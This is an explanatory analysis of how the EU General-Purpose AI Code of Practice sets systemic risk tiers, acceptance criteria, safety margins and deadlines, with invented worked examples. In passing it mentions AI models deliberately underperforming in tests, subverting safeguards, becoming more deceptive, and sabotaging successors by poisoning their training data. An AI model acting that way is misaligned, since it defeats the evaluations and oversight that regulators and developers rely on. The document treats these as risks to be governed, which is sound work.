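# Systemic risk tiers and acceptance criteria in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

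## What is the Code of Practice, and whom does it bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It is for makers of general-purpose AI models, who must show that they comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter (a signatory) commits to writing down how it will decide whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. It must then justify each release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

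A signatory makes this decision using tests called acceptance criteria. The main kind is the systemic risk tier, a measurable level of risk that depends at least partly on what a model can do. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a level of risk beyond which a model is too dangerous to sell, so each signatory proposes its own.

### Which models count

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers whose models carry systemic risk, a much smaller group, have heavier duties.

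Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and the definition is reproduced in *Article 55*, a page from the non-profit Future of Life Institute's reader's edition. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through products that other companies build on the model. Because the European Commission takes the most advanced models "at any given point in time" as the benchmark, the threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as those models improve.

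Under Article 51, whose wording in force since 27 July 2026 is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can fall into the category in two ways. Either it has high-impact capabilities, which can be established using technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Its criteria, set out in *Annex XIII* and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training computation.

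A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider that disagrees has to argue that its model lacks those capabilities.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act and has put it under review, but the July 2026 text still used 10^25. The full duties could therefore apply to many more companies than the drafters expected.

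Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly outside these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such companies become providers in their own right only in exceptional cases.

### What Article 55 requires

A provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties under Article 55(1):

- to evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
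- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- to track and document serious incidents, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls its most consequential change. Those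 systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, are a separate category, and the amending law did not change Article 55.

### Where the Code came from and what is in it

The second of the four duties matters most for acceptance criteria. It requires a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but Article 55 does not specify how much assessment is enough or how much risk may remain afterwards. Codes of practice are meant to supply this detail. According to *Article 56*, Holistic AI's copy of the provision as amended, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Those codes should include procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks in proportion to their severity and probability.

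The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, which went through several drafts over nine months. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, along with representatives of the member states and outside observers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. On 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission confirmed it as a compliance tool.

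The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and divides its ten commitments into numbered Measures.

| Commitment | What the signatory undertakes to do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Adopt, follow and update a standing document on how it manages systemic risk |
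| 2. Risk identification | Find the systemic risks that stem from the model and develop scenarios for each |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release |
| 4. Acceptance determination | Set acceptance criteria, apply them, and decide whether to proceed |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Put in safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure |
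| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| 7. Model Reports | Report to the AI Office on each model and justify proceeding with it |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibility and resources for systemic risk across the organisation |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track, document and report them |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary |

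Four risks are compulsory subjects for every signatory, whatever its model looks like. Appendix 1.4 has the list of these "specified systemic risks":

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for someone who wants such a weapon.
- Loss of control: humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
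- Cyber offence: a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model could enable the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, in large populations or in high-stakes decision-makers.

The list is a minimum, and a signatory must also search for other systemic risks itself. The Code's examples of these include major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. A signatory has less freedom in choosing its acceptance criteria for the four listed risks than for any others it finds.

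### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are mostly smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

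Meta refused to sign the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported this on the day the first signatories were named, along with the US administration's complaint that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing from the list of signatories, though absence is weaker evidence of unwillingness to sign than an announced refusal.

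The list was longer at the start. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The difference does not show how many companies withdrew, because the Commission names only signatories that agree to be named and warns that new ones may take time to appear.

The list of signatories doesn't show which companies make models with systemic risk. Providers that have no such model, and no plans for one, may still sign the Safety and Security chapter if they specify which of their models they will apply it to. A small company's signature on this chapter may therefore have little practical effect. The list also omits Meta, a large developer that refused to sign.

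### What signing does and does not do

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the same four duties under Article 55 whether it signs, never signs, or signs and later withdraws.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they have met their obligations. For those that do, the Commission has promised to focus on whether they adhere to the Code. The rest must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission suggests that they submit a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

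The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could in principle follow every Measure and still breach the Act. Signatories also agree to follow the AI Office's guidance on the Act when interpreting the chapter. Interpretations of individual commitments have begun to appear, including the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8 with recommendations and a checklist.

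Signatories do not get a "presumption of conformity", though people often say they do. In EU product law, that phrase means that a company that meets the relevant standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Article 55(2) grants this presumption for compliance with European harmonised standards, and only to the extent that a standard covers the duty in question. The Code is not a harmonised standard, and providers may rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published".

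No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears close. Harmonised standards begin with a request from the Commission to the European standardisation bodies, and the new request in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concerns high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Even the standards for high-risk systems are late, according to a recital in the same law.

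The original Article 56(6) let the Commission give a code more force by approving it through an implementing act (a binding measure that puts a law into effect) and giving it general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus replaced that paragraph and removed the power, though The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, a vendor's summary, continues to describe it. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the assessment. The Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that this Code is adequate, and the Commission's page on the Code has no mention of an implementing act.

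Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although Article 56(6) no longer contains an approval procedure, so on a strict reading it could be questioned whether any code now qualifies. The practical effect is probably small, because the Commission treats the confirmation of adequacy as sufficient and the sentence that allows providers to rely on codes does not contain the word "approved". The Commission keeps one power to impose binding detail, which is to lay down common rules by implementing act under Article 56(9) if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

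### From Framework to Model Report

A signatory starts by writing its Framework, a standing document that covers all its models. The Framework sets out the acceptance criteria and describes the company's processes and safeguards at a high level, and the AI Office receives it unredacted (Measures 1.1 and 1.4). Before placing a model on the market, the signatory carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and applies the criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps (Measure 1.2). It then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and gives the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7), but the signatory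 does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. Signatories publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk (Measure 10.2).

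## What must a provider define before it can call a risk acceptable?

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a provider to choose acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it has identified (Measure 4.1). The provider must also describe how it will use the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify why deciding this way ensures that it is. Both the criteria and the justification go into the provider's Framework under Measure 1.1(2)(a).

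### Tiers, and when a provider may use something else

The usual criterion is a systemic risk tier, which the provider must define in terms of the model's capabilities. The definition may also include propensities (what the model tends to do), risk estimates or other suitable metrics, but these cannot replace capabilities.

A tier defined by capability is an indirect measure of risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and capability is only one influence on either. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists many others, including the number of users, the provider's release strategy and how easily an attacker can remove the model's guardrails. Two models with the same hacking ability can carry quite different risks if anyone can download one and the other runs behind a monitored interface.

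Capabilities are also a better measure of some of the four specified risks than of others. A cyberattack or a chemical attack needs a capable model and a person who wants to misuse it, so testing capability covers much of what the provider controls. Loss of control depends more on how the model tends to behave, and Appendix 1.4 lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking behaviour among its possible causes. A provider may include such propensities in its loss-of-control tiers but does not have to.

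The tiers must be measurable, but the Code's glossary does not define that word. The Code accepts qualitative estimates of risk elsewhere, so a tier probably doesn't need a number. The provider does need to be able to tell whether a model has reached the tier, and a phrase like "very good at hacking" is too vague for that.

At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. A single tier is enough for a model too weak to reach it, but if the model has passed every tier in the Framework, the provider has to add another. The Framework must also describe the safeguards for each tier and forecast when the provider's models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, so the provider has to plan for a model it does not yet have. The unreached tier can be the point at which the provider expects to release with stronger safeguards, so the provider doesn't have to name a capability that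 it would refuse to release.

A provider may use other acceptance criteria instead of tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified ones. For example, a provider that finds its model could cause large-scale discrimination might argue that the harm comes from bias in ordinary use and does not rise in steps with capability, and adopt a limit on measured bias as its criterion. It could not do the same for harmful manipulation, even if the argument fitted, because manipulation is one of the four specified risks.

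Both the tiers and any substitutes must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under the recitals, signatories are to interpret every Measure in light of that purpose. A provider that set its only cyber tier absurdly high would meet the requirements that the tier be "measurable" and "not reached", but it would struggle to show that the tier was appropriate.

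### From a tier to a decision

Measure 1.1(2)(b) requires the Framework to describe, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations that the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. Safety mitigations change what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its outputs. Security mitigations protect the model itself, mainly against theft. A model's risk can therefore be judged acceptable even at a high tier, if the provider can justify the view that the safeguards for that tier make it so.

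The provider must also judge the "overall systemic risk", but the Code gives no method for doing so. It has no formula for adding a cyber risk to a manipulation risk, and no rule for a model that falls just below the limit for all four risks. One ability can also make another more dangerous. For example, a model that can both find software vulnerabilities and evade human oversight might carry a risk that neither the cyber tiers nor the loss-of-control tiers capture. The provider has to explain in its Framework how it deals with these cases.

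The evidence for the decision comes from the earlier steps of the assessment, which include estimates of the probability and severity of harm for each risk. Measure 3.4 lets a provider express these estimates in several ways:

- as a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- as a qualitative matrix, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact;
- as a quantitative matrix, with a range of percentages for probability and a range of euros for damage.

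Providers may also use semi-quantitative estimates, such as unitless scores from one to five. Whatever the format, their estimation methods must be at least state of the art.

A tier describes what the model can do, while these estimates describe how likely harm is and how bad it would be. To relate the two, a provider needs a risk model, meaning an account of how a given ability would lead to harm (Measure 3.3 requires one). For example, the provider might have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how many of them would have failed without it. The third draft required providers to produce estimates that they could compare with their acceptance criteria. The final text requires only that the decision "take into account" the information from the analysis. A provider could therefore estimate a risk as "moderate" and still decide almost entirely on a benchmark score, though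 its justification would then have to explain why the score was enough.

### The safety margin

A provider must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

The source of the risk may change after the assessment. For instance, a model may become more capable because its users connect it to new tools.

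Another source of uncertainty is the assessment itself, because testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls under-elicitation. Appendix 3.2 requires them to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and to minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms during testing. The margin allows for what they still miss, and should also reflect how accurate similar assessments were in the past. If a provider looks for qualified outside evaluators but finds none, Appendix 3.5 requires it to count their absence as a further uncertainty.

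The last area is the effectiveness of safeguards. Users may bypass safeguards or switch them off, and a model may subvert them. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it.

Under the final Code, the provider chooses the size and form of its safety margin, which need not be a number, and gives the details in the Model Report. The third draft would have required providers to use their best efforts to express margins quantitatively, with qualitative margins or conservative milestones as the fallback. That draft acknowledged that safety margins were still "a developing practice".

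### An invented example

The following provider, model and figures are invented. The provider's Framework contains a cyber tier that a model reaches when it succeeds at 40% of a set of hacking tasks, each of which would take a human expert several hours. The safeguards that the Framework requires at that tier are not yet ready.

The model succeeds at 31% of the tasks. With about 500 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly four points either way. On the test result alone, the model is below the tier even at the interval's upper bound of about 35%.

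The provider then turns to what the test could not capture. Its previous model gained about four points in the months after release, as customers gave it better tools. Outside testers had also got about two points more out of that model than the provider's own staff did. The provider adds these six points to the upper bound:

35% + 4 points + 2 points = 41%

The margin reverses the result because the provider has to treat the model as having reached the tier. The safeguards for that tier are not ready, so the provider cannot call the risk acceptable.

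The outcome depends on choices that the Code leaves to the provider. With an allowance of four points instead of six, the total would have been 39%, and the model would have passed. It would also have passed if the provider had treated the six points as a second random error, independent of the first, and combined the two as the square root of 4² + 6², which is about 7.2. That gives 31% + 7.2 points, or roughly 38%. Simple addition is the better method here because the provider expects the model to improve by about six points and is not just unsure whether it will. But an AI Office official who saw only the final figure could not tell which method the provider had used, or whether it had picked the method after seeing the score.

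The six points cover the first two kinds of uncertainty. The third matters once the provider has built the missing safeguards and wants to rely on them. The provider would then need to allow for attackers getting past those safeguards, and a few percentage points on a benchmark don't measure that possibility.

### The duty not to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must first take appropriate measures to make and keep them acceptable.

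Those measures include withholding the model, restricting access to it, withdrawing it or recalling it, as necessary. The provider must also add safeguards and reassess the risks. In the invented example, the provider could finish the safeguards for the cyber tier and repeat the assessment, or limit the model to a small group of vetted customers and assess the risk of that narrower release.

The duty covers development as well as release, so in principle a provider should stop training a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. It is less clear how this works in practice, because during development a provider may rely on lighter tests at points it chooses and could discover only late that it should have paused.

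Measure 4.2 also has no exception for models with large benefits. The first draft had one, which let a provider present a cost-benefit analysis to continue with a model it would otherwise have stopped. Under the final text, a provider that wants to count a model's benefits would have to include them in its acceptance criteria and justify that to the AI Office.

### How the rule changed between drafts

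The tier rule went through three drafts before the final version. The European Commission released the first in late 2024. It required tiers of severity, including at least one at which the risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards. The drafters were unsure what the tiers should look like and asked readers whether a standard or consensus was already forming. The Commission published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025.

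| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where tiers are compulsory | Dangerous capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk | Every identified risk | Selected risks only | Every identified risk, with an exception outside the four specified risks |
| Basis of the tiers | Severity | Open: capabilities, scenarios, expected harm, use or a mix | Open, but measurable | Capabilities, with optional additions; measurable |
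| Tier that every provider must include | One "intolerable" without safeguards | One unacceptable, potentially without safeguards | One unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Comparison between providers | Open question | Fixed, comparable scale where possible | No common scale; alignment with recognised best practice | No provision in Measure 4.1 |
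| Safeguards for each tier | Mapping from tiers or risk indicators to safeguards | Description and justification | Greatest detail that the science allows | High-level description |

The second draft came closest to a common standard. It called for providers to define their tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and to follow any AI Office guidance on which level of risk was unacceptable. It also proposed a performance indicator, the percentage of identified risks for which an unacceptable tier had been defined, with a target of 100%.

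The third draft contained neither the scale nor the indicators. The drafters explained that a common scale contradicted the freedom they had given providers to define tiers in different ways. Tiers would be difficult to compare if one company's measured hacking skill and another's measured expected damage in euros. But the drafters could have narrowed the choice of tiers instead of removing the scale. The final text did narrow the choice by requiring every tier to rest on capabilities, but it did not restore the common scale.

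The drafters also made tiers optional for risks outside the selected list, because stakeholders had told them that tiers might not suit every risk. This made the choice of listed risks more important. The second draft's list included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third's did not. The digital rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) that discrimination and privacy were now among the optional risks, although the AI Act's recitals mention both. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring a provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk to use tiers for it, unless the provider can show that they don't fit. But discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every provider must assess.

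The third draft kept the unacceptable tier and gave two examples. The cyber offence example was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The drafters added that the security needed for such a model did not yet exist. The loss of control example was a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data. A provider could not use this second example as it stands under the final text, because the tier must be based on a model's capabilities and the example describes its behaviour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also built a template framework around an unacceptable tier.

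Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) praised the third draft's measure on acceptance criteria for making release decisions more transparent. But the company, which runs a platform for sharing open models, doubted that providers could scientifically assess any of the four selected risks except cyber offence. Its doubts about biological weapons rested partly on a study of the models of the time, so they carry less weight now that models are much more capable. It also objected that developers would themselves decide what counts as "harmful" and as "manipulation", and that their commercial interests might conflict with public health. This objection remains more relevant, because the final Code defines the manipulation risk more fully but still lets developers set the tiers. A paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, complained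 more generally that some provisions were "overly complex, inflexible" or went beyond the AI Act.

The final text no longer includes the unacceptable tier. In their statement on the final version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafters give no specific reason for the removal. They mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the chapter as a whole. The critics above were all writing about the third draft, so their comments show what the drafters were hearing but do not explain the removal.

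The third draft also required the Framework to identify the conditions under which the provider would stop because its safeguards were insufficient, to set out the steps for falling back on another model, and to state, where appropriate, that no adequate safeguard yet existed for a tier. The final Measure 1.1 contains none of these requirements. The final text also omits the third draft's duty to consider further mitigation even when a risk was already acceptable.

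The final version is stricter than the third draft in some respects. The third draft committed providers to using the comparison with their criteria "to inform" the decision on whether to proceed, whereas Measure 4.2 lets them proceed only if the result is acceptable. Providers must also act when they can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable.

A provider that may proceed only when risks are acceptable must still have some idea of what would be unacceptable, even if its Framework has no tier with that name. But the AI Office can no longer count on finding that level stated in the Framework. Under the third draft, every Framework would have marked at least one level of risk as unacceptable for each selected risk, with a justification. Under the final text, the AI Office may have to infer that level from the provider's description of its method, and it may find that the provider expects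 to manage every tier with safeguards.

### No common level of acceptable risk

The Code does not define a common level of acceptable risk. It sets no maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack, no limit on expected damage, and no list of capabilities that rule out a release.

Two companies could therefore get the same test results for equally capable models and reach opposite decisions, each following its own Framework. If a competitor of the invented provider set its cyber tier at 50%, a model at 41% after the margin would be below it. The competitor would still have to justify the 50% figure, but the Code contains no reference level for the AI Office to compare it with.

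CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in its analysis of the final chapter that other people may tolerate less risk than the providers who set the level. It saw some protection in having providers define their criteria beforehand. That protection depends on when providers must fix the criteria and how freely they can revise them. CSET also reported that earlier assessments of frontier AI companies had found thresholds for acceptable risk to be "almost universally undefined". A written and justified rule is a real improvement on that practice, even if each company writes its own.

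## When must the criteria be fixed, and can they be changed afterwards?

Commentators often describe the acceptance criteria as fixed in advance. CSET wrote that providers define their tiers "preemptively" and so "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) refers to "pre-determined acceptance criteria", and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* has a section titled "Pre-commitment Through Risk Tiers".

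A provider must have criteria before it releases a model, but the Code does not expressly require it to have them before testing begins. The provider can also change the criteria later.

### Deadlines for the Framework

The criteria are part of the Framework, so they share its deadlines. Measure 1.1 requires a provider to confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk or two weeks before placing that model on the market, whichever comes first. Samwald and colleagues define a Framework as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The AI Office must receive the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirmation (Measure 1.4). A provider that used all the time allowed could deliver it about one week before launch.

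The four-week period can start early. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, providers can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate computing power to large training runs in advance. For a planned run, the Framework may therefore be due months before the final tests, which is the best argument for CSET's reading.

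But some providers may find out late that their model crosses the threshold, for instance because of extra fine-tuning a month before launch. The deadline that then applies is two weeks before launch. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. A provider that tested its model during the last four weeks before launch could therefore confirm its criteria halfway through testing, when it already had some of the results.

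Companies that already have a Framework may have even more freedom, because the Code is unclear about how late they can amend a tier after seeing a new model's results. The two-week deadline refers to "the model", which suggests that it applies again to the version of the Framework used for each new release. However, the glossary distinguishes a Framework from "an update thereof", and Measure 1.3, which governs updates, contains no two-week rule. If the deadline doesn't apply to updates, a provider could approve a new tier the day before launch.

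The order of steps in the Code gives CSET's claim some support. Under Commitment 1, the provider creates the Framework and then implements it, and under Measure 4.1 it must "apply" its criteria to reach a decision, so the criteria must exist before the decision. But a provider could write its criteria after the tests and before the decision and still satisfy the wording. The European Commission's third draft was clearer because it had providers compare their results with "pre-defined" criteria. The final Commitment 4 omits that word. The omission is weak evidence of what the drafters intended, but it removes the clearest textual basis for CSET's claim.

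If tests show that a model has reached every tier its provider defined, the provider must add a tier after seeing the results, because the Code requires one that the model has not reached.

The AI Office could still object that a tier written to fit a known result isn't "appropriate", but that is harder to prove than a missed deadline.

### A dated example

The provider and model below are invented, and the dates ignore public holidays. This is the provider's first model with systemic risk.

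| Date | What happens | Source of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January 2027 | The provider starts a training run that it knows will exceed 10^25 operations | Article 52(1): two weeks to notify |
| 25 January | It notifies the Commission | Article 52(1) |
| 22 February | It confirms its Framework on the last permitted day | Measure 1.1: four weeks |
| 1 March | The AI Office receives the Framework | Measure 1.4: five business days |
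| March and April | The provider runs quick automated tests at trigger points during training | Measure 1.2 |
| 3 to 28 May | It carries out the evaluations for the full assessment | Appendix 3.4: 20 business days |
| 21 June | It launches the model, and the Model Report is due | Measure 7.7 |
| 12 July | Last day for the full report if the provider uses the permitted delay | Measure 7.7: 15 business days |
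| 21 December | An updated Model Report is due, counting from the launch | Measure 7.6: six months |
| 21 June 2028 | A Framework assessment is due | Measure 1.3: 12 months |

In this example, the provider confirms its criteria ten weeks before the main evaluations begin, much as CSET describes. By then, however, it has already trained the model for six weeks without a confirmed Framework. Measure 4.2 lets a provider proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable, and the Code does not specify how a provider should decide this before it has confirmed any criteria.

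The provider also learns a good deal about the model before May from the lighter evaluations it runs at trigger points. It can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or the tools the model can use, among other things. The evaluations need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, but they could show that the model is close to a tier.

Suppose the May evaluations then put the model above the Framework's cyber tier. On the looser reading of the deadlines, the provider could approve a higher tier on Friday 18 June, launch on Monday 21 June and send the AI Office the new Framework on Friday 25 June. The Model Report has to justify the decision to proceed, so the AI Office would probably learn of the change from that report a few days earlier, but still not before the launch.

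The provider can put off the full Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding, including the safety margins, and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The evaluation results and the description of the safeguards can wait for the full report, so in the example the AI Office could receive the provider's argument three weeks before most of the evidence.

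After launch, the provider must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The grounds listed in Measure 7.6 include a serious incident, a change in the model's capabilities and a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the provider itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete a new full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

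The six-monthly update applies only to a provider's most capable models. A provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code, has a looser version of this rule. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, and says none is needed if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. This rule doesn't mention propensities or affordances, so a model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable might not get its six-monthly update. OpenAI's separate promise to update a report whose justification no longer holds might cover that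 case.

### How a provider can change its criteria

Measure 1.3 requires providers to update their Framework "as appropriate" to keep its information current and the Framework at least state-of-the-art. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the Framework changed. Providers can raise or lower a tier, and the Measure does not ban changes while a model is under assessment.

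A provider must also assess the Framework at least every 12 months, starting from the date it places the model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been or will be materially undermined. The assessment covers whether the Framework suits the provider's models now and over the next 12 months, and whether the provider has followed it. The provider has to record each departure from the Framework, with the reasons, and draw up a remediation plan if it might depart from it again. A company that ignored a tier would therefore have to record this, unless it had changed the tier first, in which case it would only have to record the change.

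The state-of-the-art requirement limits how far a provider can loosen its criteria. The glossary defines best practice as the methods, accepted among providers, that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks", and the state of the art as going beyond that. A provider could not justify raising a tier just because several large competitors had raised theirs, since a change in common practice would not make the higher tier the best way to mitigate risk. Because the Code has no common scale, the AI Office would need its own view of good practice to enforce the requirement.

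The AI Office receives every update and can see from the changelog what was revised. The public gets at most a summary, so it may see less. OpenAI has gone further and promised to publish a changelog of material updates, with justifications, within 30 days.

A provider can also keep a tier but change the test for it. Anthropic (2026) records an example from 2024 in the public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has used since 2023. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy with tests it considered stronger, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Under the Code, the provider would describe a new test to the AI Office in the Model Report, but the Framework needs only a high-level description of how the provider assesses risk, so a change of test might never appear in a changelog.

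Providers could remove much of the doubt themselves. Measure 1.1(4) requires the Framework to describe how the provider will update it, and a provider could commit there to judging each model by the version in force when its evaluations began. CSET's description would then be accurate for that provider, but the Code does not require this commitment.

### Forecasts of the next tier

The Framework's forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far (Measure 1.1(2)(c)) make some late changes easier to notice. For each risk with tiers, the provider can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may use surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other providers. It must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. After release, the provider must use best efforts to gather information that would improve these forecasts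 (Measure 3.5).

The hypothetical provider might estimate in February a 20% chance that one of its models will reach the next cyber tier by the end of 2027, and a 70% chance by the end of 2028. A model that reached the tier in May 2027 would not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen fairly often. But the AI Office could ask why the safeguards for that tier were not further along, or why the provider had decided, just as a model reached the tier, that it was set in the wrong place.

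Forecasts alone are a weak constraint. A wide enough range of dates fits almost any outcome, and signatories are entitled to have their information about future developments read as subject to change. The forecasts also depend on tiers that the provider sets, so a provider can push back a forecast date by raising the tier.

### The lighter route for similar models

For some models, a provider can rely partly on a comparison with an older model, which Appendix 2 calls a "safe reference model". The older model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with a finding of acceptable risk and a Model Report to the AI Office. The provider must also have enough information about it to make the comparison, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

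The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

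The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need independent external evaluators for it. If the model qualifies for all identified risks, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. The provider must still determine that the risks are acceptable. The route is meant for smaller or derivative models. A new flagship model that performs clearly better on hacking tests could not use it for cyber offence, though it might still qualify for another risk.

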